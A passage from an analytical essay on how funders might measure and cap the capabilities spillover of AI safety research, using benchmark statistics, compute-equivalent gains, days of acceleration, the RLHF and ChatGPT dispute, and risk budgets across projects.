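*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models choose harmful tools, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and their Chatbot Arena ratings. This fits the 2024 results, in which scores tended to rise with capabilities on tests of what a model knows but not on tests of how it behaves.

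The main criticism is that these correlations can be unstable. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of them, R-Judge, a model decides whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Across nine models, the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of 0.85 with its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but the correlation was 0.16 across 20 models.

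In another comparison, the correlation between R-Judge and a different safety benchmark was −0.64 across seven models and 0.02 across 18. Among random groups of seven drawn from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

A sample of 26 models is better, but still small. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 40% across 26 independent models is compatible with a true value from about zero to 70%. Models from the same company tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. The estimates are therefore too imprecise to decide whether a benchmark passes or fails at the 40% line.

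### A benchmark's correlation is not a project's spillover

A capabilities correlation describes how a group of existing models performs on a benchmark, not what a particular project did to a particular model, so a funder who looks only at correlations can misjudge a project. TruthfulQA has a correlation of 81.2%, but a team could raise a model's score by adding a filter that catches common myths, with almost no effect on the model's other abilities. Teaching a model to reason much better about every request could make it resist jailbreaks, and might also improve its general capabilities a great deal, even though the Human Jailbreaks test has a correlation of −31.4%.

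A benchmark's correlation with capabilities also doesn't depend on how much the models' scores differ. If every model scored between 80% and 81% on a safety test, with the more capable models always slightly ahead, the correlation would be 100%.

A high correlation is still a useful warning, because it suggests that researchers could raise the safety score just by building a stronger model. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with general capabilities. To apply a spillover threshold, though, the team has to compare its own model with a matched baseline.

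### How small a gain the test can detect

Imagine a laboratory that gives the treated model and the baseline 1,000 questions each, drawn separately from the same large pool. Both models get about 70% right. Even if they are equally able, one will usually score a little higher by luck. The gap has to be larger than this before it is statistically significant at the usual 5% level:

detection limit = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

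With p = 0.7 and n = 1,000, the limit is about 4 percentage points. It shrinks with the square root of n, so reducing it to 1 point takes about 16,000 questions. Even then, a true gain of exactly 1 point would be significant only about half the time, because the measured gap would fall below the limit as often as above it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the laboratory would need about 33,000 questions.

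A paired test is much cheaper. Both models answer the same questions, and the laboratory looks at the questions that only one of them gets right. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, no longer add noise. If q is the share that only one model gets right, the limit for a small gap is roughly 1.96 × √(q / n):

| Test | Limit with 1,000 questions | Questions for a 1-point limit | Questions for an 80% chance of catching a 1-point gain |
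|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 4.0 points | 16,000 | 33,000 |
| Same questions, q = 10% | 2.0 points | 3,800 | 7,800 |
| Same questions, q = 4% | 1.2 points | 1,500 | 3,100 |

Pairing results by question suits safety research because a treated model and its baseline are usually similar and so make many of the same mistakes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers who compare models publish the question-by-question differences along with their standard errors, which measure how much a result would vary by chance.

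Many published error bars are too narrow. If a laboratory asks 200 questions in five wordings each, it gets 1,000 answers but much less information than 1,000 separate questions would give, because a model that misses one wording will probably miss the others. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. If a laboratory's standard errors are half as large as they should be, its claimed detection limit of 2 points is actually 4.

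Small test sets are an old problem too. Card and colleagues found in 2020 that standard language test sets were too small to detect many of the differences that papers called significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library that calculates how many questions a comparison needs, cites their work.

### Why "no significant gain" does not mean "no gain"

Suppose a paired test with 1,000 questions and q = 10% finds a gain of 0.4 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.6 to 2.4 points. The gain is not statistically significant, but the true gain could plausibly be 2 points. If the spillover threshold were 1 point, this result could not show whether the method exceeded it.

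With 40,000 questions and the same measured gain, the interval would run from about 0.1 to 0.7. The gain would now be significant evidence of spillover, so the method would fail a zero rule. But the whole interval would be below 1 point, so the spillover would be small enough to pass a 1-point cap.

To show that an effect is small, statisticians use an equivalence test. Before seeing any data, the team chooses the largest effect it is willing to ignore, then checks whether the data rule out anything larger. The test for disposition drift, meaning changes in how a model tends to behave, works this way. It also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference it finds is due to a fault in the procedure.

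As a positive control, the team could also test a version of the model with a little extra ordinary training, which ought to make it more capable. If the benchmarks don't detect that gain, they would probably miss a similar gain from the safety method.

After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found no significant link between three safety scores and success at ordinary agent tasks. But with about 20 models, they had at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was roughly 0.62 or more, so they don't claim that the scores and task success are unrelated.

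If a project passes whenever its test shows "no significant gain", the laboratory has an incentive to use as few questions as possible, because a small test is less likely to detect a gain. Food-law detection limits similarly gave companies no reason to offer more sensitive tests. It is better to require the laboratory to show that the gain is below 1 point, since a small test then makes it harder to pass. The limit has to be above zero, because no finite test can rule out every gain.

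### What a careful test can still miss

A benchmark that is too easy hides gains. A model that already scores 98% can improve by at most 2 points, however much more capable it becomes. Saturation distorts safety scores as well. In *Libra-Leaderboard* (2024), which ranks models by both safety and capability, the average score was above 0.9 on about a third of the safety tasks. A method that raised a safety score from 97% to 99% would prevent two thirds of the remaining failures, but a ratio rule would count this as a gain of only 2 points.

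Some gains appear only in larger models, but researchers usually develop a method on small ones because they are cheap. In a hypothetical case, the gain might be 0.2 points in a small model, 0.5 in one ten times as large and 1.1 in one a hundred times as large. A team that tested only the smallest model would report 0.2. Testing at several sizes would show whether the gain was growing, though it could not rule out a sudden jump at an untested size.

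Other gains come later, when somebody combines the method with something else. No test of adversarial training on image classifiers would have predicted its benefit to language models. A funder could ask for a second test after a year or two, using whatever other people had built from the method. The second test would come too late to stop the method's publication, but it would help in judging the next method of the same kind.

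Selective reporting is easier to prevent. A team that runs 12 independent benchmarks on a method with no effect has a 46% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. A team that wants its work to look harmless can leave out the benchmarks that improved, or choose the metric that suits it. On R-Judge, two measures of the same models' answers had correlations of 0.76 and 0.16 with MMLU. The measure with the higher correlation is the benchmark's headline score, and a program that labeled every record unsafe would get 0.690 on it, beating five of the 21 models.

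Ren and colleagues point to public relations and grant applications as reasons to present capability work as safety work. They also doubt that good habits are enough. Early research on image corruption used metrics that controlled for general capability, but later work drifted back to metrics that did not.

*evalci* applies the usual correction for multiple tests to every comparison, including those a team might prefer not to report. This correction prevents false claims of improvement, but it also makes each gain harder to call significant, which suits a team that hopes to find no spillover. An equivalence test avoids this problem if the team has to show that the gain is below the limit on every benchmark. Running more benchmarks then gives the method more chances to fail, so the funder should choose the list before the results come in.

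## Converting spillover into compute and calendar time

A funder cannot add a 2-point gain on a coding test to a 2-point gain on a history test, because moving from 50% to 52% on one may take much less improvement than moving from 90% to 92% on the other. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares ways of improving finished models by converting each result into the extra training compute that would produce the same gain. A funder can then convert compute into calendar time to estimate how much sooner a project might bring more capable systems.

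### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the improvement a method gives. Researchers calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a model without the method, using an amount of compute C, and measure its performance.
2. Train a second model with the method and the same C, and measure its performance too.
3. Estimate how much compute, C′, a model without the method would need to do as well as the second one.
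4. Divide C′ by C.

A gain of 1 means no improvement, and a gain of 2 means the method is worth a doubling of the training budget.

The third step usually involves some guesswork, because few teams can afford to train a series of larger models. Davidson and colleagues' estimate for process supervision is typical. OpenAI researchers had trained a model to check mathematical solutions by having people grade every step, instead of grading only the final answer. OpenAI presented this as a benefit for alignment as well, since it rewards reasoning that people approve of. It raised the score on a mathematics test by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the training compute, but without the method, had scored 20 points higher than a smaller one. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, the gain is:

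200^(8/20) ≈ 8

On that test, grading the steps improved performance about as much as using eight times the compute. But the logarithmic assumption can produce very inaccurate estimates. For a model trained further on carefully cleaned scientific papers, it gave a gain of 1,700 on one mathematics benchmark and 5 on another. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates were implausibly high.

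The two benchmarks also show why a gain on one task is poor evidence of general spillover. Extra training compute improves performance on almost every task, whereas teaching a model to use a calculator improves arithmetic but not translation. A funder who wants to measure general spillover has to find C′ on a broad set of tasks.

The gain can also depend on the amount of compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small language models with older and newer designs. Replacing the LSTM, a common design before 2017, with the Transformer, the basis of most large language models since, gave a 7.9-fold gain at one level of performance and a 29-fold gain at a more demanding one. Most of the smaller changes they tested gave about the same gain at every size. Several improvements together gave less than the product of their separate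 gains, so multiplying the gains from many projects could overstate the total.

### Days of acceleration

Suppose a team develops a training method that makes a model's reasoning easier to monitor and also reaches the same result with 3% less training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is 1 / 0.97, or about 1.031.

Days of acceleration are the number of days by which an advance brings forward a given level of capability. If the efficiency of training methods grows by a factor of g each year, then:

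days = 365 × ln(gain) / ln(g)

The monitoring method is worth about 10 days of progress if growth is threefold a year, and about 5 days if it is tenfold, because the field would then make up a 3% difference sooner.

These figures assume that the leading laboratories adopt the method. If there is only a 20% chance of that, the expected acceleration falls from 10 days to 2, although the actual acceleration would be either 10 days or none. Adoption by a laboratory six months behind the leaders would not make the most capable systems arrive sooner, but it might increase competition.

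The choice of g also depends on what the funder wants to know. Progress comes from companies buying more computing power as well as from better methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models has grown 4.1 times a year. With threefold growth in efficiency, the combined growth is about 12.3 times a year, and at that rate the 3% saving would bring a given model forward by only about 4 days. The 10-day figure counts only progress in methods. It is the more cautious choice for a threshold, and the simpler one, because it doesn't require a forecast of chip purchases.

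A benchmark would probably not detect the hypothetical project's gain. If ten times as much compute normally adds 10 points to a score, a gain equivalent to 1.031 times as much compute adds about 0.13 points. Even if the two versions of the model disagreed on only 4% of questions, the laboratory would need about 90,000 questions to detect a gain that small. It is easier to measure how much compute each version needs to predict text equally well, as long as the method affects pretraining.

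### How fast methods are improving

A widely cited estimate is that the efficiency of language-model training rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a hundredfold improvement at small training budgets. They attribute most of the rest to changes that help more as budgets grow, especially the switch to Transformers.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a smaller and more direct experiment. They trained models using different combinations of the public methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data gave a 12.0-fold gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The two effects were mostly independent, so it seems fair to multiply them, which gives a gain of about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Patel and Han used small budgets and published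 techniques, so the rate inside the leading companies could be much higher.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies and guesses how the companies calculate them. In a hypothetical example, a company trains its 2026 model with three times the compute it used in 2025. It estimates that its 2025 methods would have needed 3.3 times as much compute as the 2026 model to match the result, so it reports a gain of 3.3. If it had used the 2026 methods with the 2025 compute budget, the gain might have been only 2.5, because the first calculation includes benefits that the new methods provide only at a larger scale.

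Here is what the 3% saving is worth at these rates:

| Assumed yearly growth | Basis | Days of acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | Patel and Han, small public models | 18 |
| 2.5 times | The 22,000-fold estimate for 2012–2023 | 12 |
| 3 times | Illustrative rate | 10 |
| 10 times | Company rumours that Davidson mentions | 5 |
| 12.3 times | Threefold efficiency and 4.1-fold compute | 4 |

The answers differ by a factor of about four, which is tolerable for a rough limit. Uncertainty about the gain itself can matter more. Davidson gives another invented example, in which a design is worth 1.1 times the compute in a small training run and 4 times in a run 100,000 times as large. At threefold annual growth, a team that tested only the small run would report about a month of acceleration, while testing the large run would give about 15 months.

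### What pretraining loss shows

The most recent public data are on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next. A lower loss is better. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the loss for the company's models and proposed that developers use it as a shared measure for pacing AI progress.

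*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to the published results. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. A safety method that lowered it by 0.001 would be worth about 17 days of progress at the old rate and just over 2 days at the new one.

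The new rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) points to public reports that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated over that time all at once. If so, the new rate is partly the result of clearing a backlog, and a funder who used it to judge later projects would count too few days for their spillover. It would be safer to report both rates until there are more data.

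Pretraining loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's safe-completion training also works mainly in that stage, so a rule based on loss would have recorded little or no spillover from it.

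Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that companies' scores are hard to compare because they split text into tokens differently and use different data. This is a serious problem for a limit that covers all companies, but it matters much less for a spillover test, because the treated model and its baseline come from the same laboratory.

### The capabilities index and time horizons

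The Epoch Capabilities Index covers finished models, including the effects of reinforcement learning. It comes from the research group Epoch AI and uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. In its basic form, a model's expected score on a benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. Because many models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks, the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

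Dividing a difference in index points by the index's yearly rise converts it into calendar time. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) did this for what appeared to be two versions of the same Anthropic model. They differed by 1.6 to 1.7 points on a variant of the index that was rising by 29 points a year, so the gap was worth about three weeks. At that rate, 10 days is about 0.8 points, a small difference to measure reliably from a limited set of benchmarks.

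The trend has also changed more than once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts begun in 2024, noted that OpenAI's progress on the index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. So if one laboratory is much more likely than others to adopt a method, its own trend is a better guide than the industry's.

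METR's time horizon is easier to picture. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to about three and a half, or about tenfold growth a year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give METR's latest figure, 3.6 months. Multiplying the doubling time by the number of doublings converts a change in horizon into days. A safety method that raised a model's horizon from 20 hours to 21 would add 0.07 of a doubling, or about 8 days.

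*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move these horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplied both models' horizons by the same factor would not affect a spillover test, which uses only their ratio. The larger difficulty is having enough long tasks to distinguish a 20-hour horizon from a 21-hour one.

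The tenfold growth in time horizons and the rumoured tenfold growth in efficiency are separate quantities, though easy to confuse. Putting the horizon figure into the compute formula would give a meaningless number of days.

### If somebody else would have found it

Counterfactual spillover is the part of an advance that no one else would have produced at about the same time. Suppose another team would have discovered the same 3% saving six months after the hypothetical project did. Models trained in those six months might arrive up to 10 days early. After that, developers would have had the saving anyway, so the project would do very little to directly speed up later models.

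The spillover therefore matters only if nobody else would have found the method before developers build the systems the funder is worried about. If the funder thinks there is a 25% chance that nobody would have, the 2 expected days become half a day.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, disputed this kind of reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. It argued that researchers don't quickly pick up every good idea. Asking models to reason step by step, for example, took a few years to spread beyond a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon. Conjecture also argued that small early gains have large later effects because progress is exponential. If every alignment researcher excused a small acceleration, it said, these would soon add up to a large one.

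The first point is a good reason to ask for evidence that rivals are close, such as similar unpublished work or several teams trying the same approach. That point was probably stronger in early 2023, when fewer people and no capable AI agents were working on these problems.

If capability triples every year and a method multiplies it by 1.031, capability reaches every later level 10 days sooner. The absolute gap in capability keeps growing, but the lead stays at 10 days, and it shrinks to 5 days if growth later speeds up to tenfold a year. Exponential growth is therefore a weaker reason to worry about small early gains than it seems. Such a gain brings a catastrophe much closer only if it also speeds up research, for example by attracting investment. If a project's only effect is that a discovery comes six months early, its consequences should also come at most about six months early.

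### The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known case of possible spillover from safety research. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts these choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

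Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017, partly as a foundation for more ambitious ways of supervising AI systems.

Converting compute-equivalent gain into calendar time gives an implausible result for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Davidson and colleagues put its gain at more than 3,900 for following instructions and more than 130 on some other language benchmarks, but found no gain on many benchmarks. If compute grows threefold a year, a general gain of 3,900 would mean more than seven years of acceleration, and nobody in the dispute believes the acceleration was close to that large. Training with human feedback made models far better at doing what people asked, but it didn't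 make them better at everything.

Christiano's "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and perhaps brought powerful AI a few days closer. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about 4 days. He also expects safety research in general to produce only a small share of total capability gains, because safety researchers are few and mostly aren't trying to speed up AI.

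Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, replied that this left out the effect of ChatGPT. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and by January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Habryka judged that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that its effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He credited most of its success to RLHF.

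Christiano at first found the $10 billion figure unreasonable, partly because he had a narrower kind of investment in mind. Habryka was counting total spending on AI of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023, so the extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he could probably accept. He guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that the ChatGPT release brought advanced AI one to four weeks closer. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money went more directly into building general AI than most AI spending does, and he saw some chance that the race had made a huge difference.

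So the two were closer on ChatGPT than "a few days" and "$10 billion" suggest. The figure of a few days covers one researcher's work over several years, while the figure of one to four weeks covers a whole product. Converting the product figure into one for the safety research behind it requires two more assumptions.

Christiano and Habryka disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the free and convenient chat interface, and to the public not having noticed how good language models already were. He thought that training on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well. Habryka thought RLHF made it much easier to stop a chatbot from saying things that would embarrass its owner. The closest thing to a controlled comparison was between OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, because only the second used RLHF with a reward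 model. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that showed real but modest differences, though the two models may also have had different training data.

Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in early 2023. Some people guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, in which case it might show what the alternative to RLHF looked like. Christiano answered that it was a poor example because it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

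They also disagreed about whether others would have developed RLHF in time. Christiano thought it increasingly certain that somebody would as it became more valuable, and pointed to John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety, and that the only other company with a similar system was Anthropic, where many of the same people had gone. Habryka's reply is fair evidence that safety researchers developed the method first, but weaker evidence that companies would have gone without it for long once chatbots were making money.

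A rough calculation shows how much these assumptions matter. The first row uses the middle of Christiano's range and of Habryka's. Habryka did put RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact at half or more, but the other percentages are invented:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration from ChatGPT | 2.5 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Share of it due to RLHF | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that nobody else would have supplied RLHF in time | 25% | 80% |
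| Expected acceleration from the safety research | About 1 day | About 34 days |

The estimates for ChatGPT differ by a factor of about five, and the two percentages combined differ by a factor of eight. Better data on investment would therefore resolve less than half of the disagreement, measured on a logarithmic scale. A funder could learn more by asking, before a project starts, what developers would use instead and who else is working on it.

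Christiano also objects that not all days are equally valuable. He argues that most useful safety work will happen when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones, and that holding back RLHF would have let people underestimate AI for longer, followed by a more abrupt catch-up. On this view, losing a week in 2018 did little harm because few people were using the time to reduce risk. Conjecture answers that finding out what existing models can do itself advances capabilities. Measuring acceleration in days cannot settle this disagreement, because it leaves out what people would have done with the lost time.

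### Interpretability and the design of new models

In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published research on induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head helps the model predict "Dalloway" after the next "Mrs". Anthropic does this kind of interpretability research largely for safety.

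A year later, Michael Poli and colleagues introduced Hyena in the paper *Hyena Hierarchy*. Hyena is an alternative to attention, the mechanism that lets a Transformer relate each word to the others. They used small recall and copying tasks, based on interpretability research that included Olsson's, to work out which properties of attention a replacement would need. In models with fewer than a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), Hyena matched a Transformer's quality with 20% less training compute on passages of about 2,000 tokens, or word fragments.

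A 20% saving is a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25, or about 74 days at threefold growth a year. This is an upper estimate of the acceleration from safety research. The saving might not hold in models hundreds of times as large, and Transformers remained the standard design for large language models afterwards. The new design also drew on both the interpretability findings and earlier work on efficient alternatives to attention. If the findings deserved 10% of the credit and the design had a 5% chance of wide adoption (both figures are invented), the expected acceleration would be about 9 hours.

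Even that estimate could be too low, because it covers only one use of the findings. The Mamba paper, which introduced another alternative to the Transformer, also tested its model on an induction-head task. Testing Olsson's models for spillover in 2022 would have found none, since the research described existing models without changing them. An interpretability funder would have to estimate the number and value of later uses, with no matched baseline to show what would have happened if nobody had understood induction heads.

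### Evaluations that became targets

Safety researchers also build tests to find out when a model has become dangerous, and developers can then train models on the skills those tests measure. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that human programmers had checked. OpenAI said it wanted better measurements for its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks, which treated the ability to do software engineering without help as a sign of growing autonomy. Two months later, Anthropic promoted a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by reporting that its score on the test had risen from 33.4% to 49.0%.

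This does not show that the test made models better at programming. Companies already had strong commercial reasons to improve coding, and the start-up Cognition had advertised its coding agent in March 2024 with a score on the original SWE-bench, which came from university researchers. The counterfactual spillover is therefore only the progress gained from having a cleaned-up test instead of a flawed one. It may be a few days or nothing, and it would be hard to separate from the effect of reasoning models, which arrived in the same months.

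An evaluation has no compute-equivalent gain of its own, because it doesn't change how efficiently a model trains. It can speed up AI progress only if people decide to work on what it measures or competitors learn from it what is possible. Companies take the second risk seriously. Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gives competitors a clearer view of its position, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because that evidence might speed up other developers. Some critics think METR underestimates how much its own work speeds up AI.

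One way to estimate a public test's effect on a skill is to compare progress on that skill before and after the test appeared, using similar skills without a public test as the baseline. If models had been improving equally fast at both, and then improved 10% faster at the tested skill for a year, the test would have brought that skill forward by about 36 days. General capabilities would speed up by less if some of the gain came from developers moving staff and training data away from other skills, as it might.

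## Fixing the number for one project and for a whole field

Days of acceleration give funders a common unit, but someone still has to decide how many days are too many. A funder can set a limit for a single project by asking how much acceleration its safety benefit would justify, or set a total for the whole field and divide it among projects.

### The break-even point for one project

Suppose that bringing advanced AI forward by a month adds 0.5 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe. This figure is invented. A day then adds about 0.017 points, so a project with 2 expected days of acceleration, like the 3% compute saving, adds 0.033 points, or about 1 in 3,000. The project does more good than harm only if:

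risk reduction > added risk per day × expected days

If the total risk were 10%, the project would have to remove more than one three-hundredth of it.

The comparison should account for the chance of adoption on both sides. The saving was worth 10 days if the leading laboratories adopted the method, and there was a 20% chance that they would. Suppose adoption would also lower the risk by 0.1 points. The expected reduction is then only 0.02 points, which is less than the 0.033 points required, so the project fails. An easy mistake is to compare the full 0.1 points with the threshold, which makes the benefit look three times as large as it needs to be.

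### What a month of delay is worth

Nobody has measured how much risk a month of delay removes, but several people have published forecasts that imply a figure. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), forecasters gave an example with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development goes at full speed. They thought the United States could reduce this to about 40% by regulating its companies strictly while staying ahead of China, which they estimated would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. If a year of extra time accounted for the whole reduction, each month would be worth 2.9 percentage points, but the forecasters don't claim this, and some of the reduction would come from the regulation.

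Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, also put the risk at 75% with almost no safety effort and at 7% with strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work. That is an average reduction of 0.57 percentage points a month. The first few months would probably reduce the risk by more than the average, because researchers would do the most useful work first.

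In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan used the AI Futures Project's figures to model how a laboratory should divide its computing power. Gan also tried much lower starting risks, partly because surveys report medians of 5 to 10%. In each case, a 12-month pause removes the same proportion of the accumulated risk.

| Basis | Risk at full speed | Risk with more time | Points per month | Cost of 2 days |
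|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 75% | 40%, about 1 year | 2.9 | 0.19 points |
| Gan, lower case | 25% | 10%, 1 year | 1.2 | 0.08 points |
| Greenblatt | 75% | 7%, about 10 years | 0.57 | 0.04 points |
| Invented figure | | | 0.5 | 0.03 points |
| Gan, lowest case | 5% | 1.9%, 1 year | 0.26 | 0.02 points |

A project that lowered the risk by 0.1 points could justify about 1 day of acceleration on the highest estimate and nearly 12 days on the lowest. Two of the rows are scaled versions of the first, so the estimates are less independent than they look.

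The higher figures probably overstate the harm from spillover from a project that finishes today. They apply to extra time during the most dangerous stage, when AI systems can do most AI research themselves. A method that brings every future milestone forward by 2 days does not change the length of that stage. People lose 2 days of preparation before it, which may be worth much less. One of the higher figures would be appropriate for a method that shortened the dangerous stage.

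Delay also has a cost, which all of these estimates leave out. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considered only the interests of people alive now. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system might cure most of what kills them. If people have 40 years left on average without such a system and 1,400 with one, launching it at once gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it, as long as the risk x that it kills everyone satisfies:

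(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. But never launching is a weak alternative, so Bostrom also considered waiting while safety research lowers the risk. If the risk starts low, it is usually best to launch immediately. If it starts higher, a delay is worthwhile, typically of less than ten years. The wait should be short if safety research progresses very fast, because the danger soon passes, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little.

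A rough calculation puts this in the same unit. About 170,000 people die each day, or 0.06% of the world's population each month. If a successful system would prevent nearly all of those deaths and a catastrophe would kill everyone, a month's delay has to lower the risk by more than 0.06 points to be worth it for people alive now. Every estimate in the table is above that. But for someone who puts the total risk at 1% and expects a year's delay to halve it, the reduction is only about 0.04 points a month, so they should welcome spillover if they count only people alive now. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer delay for the same reduction in risk.

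### Starting from a total

The AI Futures Project gives a real example of working down from a total, though for the risk from AI companies as a whole and not for spillover. It starts with the 40% and, assuming three leading companies, derives a limit of roughly 1% risk per company per month. Spreading the 40% evenly over three companies and 18 months, with compounding, gives about 0.9%. If the rules stretched the 18 months to 30, the same total would allow only about 0.6%. The forecasters call the limit enormously high, noting that American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

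A spillover budget would work the same way. If funders agreed that all safety research together may add at most 0.5 points of risk in a year, the invented rate of 0.5 points a month would allow 30 days of acceleration. A rate of 2.9 points a month would allow only about 5 days, and a rate of 0.26 would allow 58.

Dividing 30 days equally among 200 projects would give each one 0.15 days, or less than four hours. That would be wasteful, because many projects would need none of their share and a few good ones would need far more. A better method is to rank projects by how much risk they remove per day of acceleration, then approve them in that order until the budget runs out. Here are four invented projects:

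| Project | Risk reduction | Acceleration | Reduction per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 points | 3 days | 0.10 points |
| B | 0.20 points | 4 days | 0.05 points |
| C | 0.06 points | 3 days | 0.02 points |
| D | 0.03 points | 3 days | 0.01 points |

With a budget of 10 days, a funder would approve A, B and C. This agrees with the break-even test, since 3 days add 0.05 points of risk, which is less than C removes but more than D removes. With a budget of only 7 days, the funder would have to turn down C even though it does more good than harm. A budget that keeps excluding such projects is either too small or meant to guard against something the break-even test leaves out, such as many projects going wrong together.

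### Why a limit on each project is not enough

If 200 safety projects in a year each produce 2 expected days of acceleration, and their gains add up, the total is 400 days. That year of research would then bring advanced AI more than a year closer, even though every project stayed within a 2-day limit.

The true total would probably be lower. Several improvements together often give less than the product of their separate gains, as Gundlach and colleagues found, and other people would have made some of the discoveries anyway. Even if only a quarter of the 400 days were counterfactual, the remaining 100 would be more than three times the 30-day budget.

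Requiring every project to pass the break-even test doesn't fully solve this. Suppose each of the 200 projects lowers the risk by 0.04 points through its safety gains and raises it by 0.033 through acceleration. If these effects simply add together, the field removes 8 points of risk and adds 6.7. But safety gains overlap too, because two monitors may catch the same dangerous action. If overlap halved the safety gains and left the acceleration unchanged, the field would remove 4 points and add 6.7, making a catastrophe more likely even though each project passed the test.

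A cumulative budget limits the total over a period. It also removes much of the reason to split projects, because three papers that use 2 days each count the same as one paper that uses 6. Splitting can still help a team avoid review if smaller projects go through an easier procedure, so a funder should add up work that shares a method or codebase, including work from the previous year or two.

If a funder approves projects in the order they arrive, weak projects approved in January can use up the budget before a strong one arrives in October. Releasing part of the budget each quarter and ranking the proposals would help. If there are several funders, they also need to agree on their shares, because ten funders who each allow 30 days have together allowed 300.

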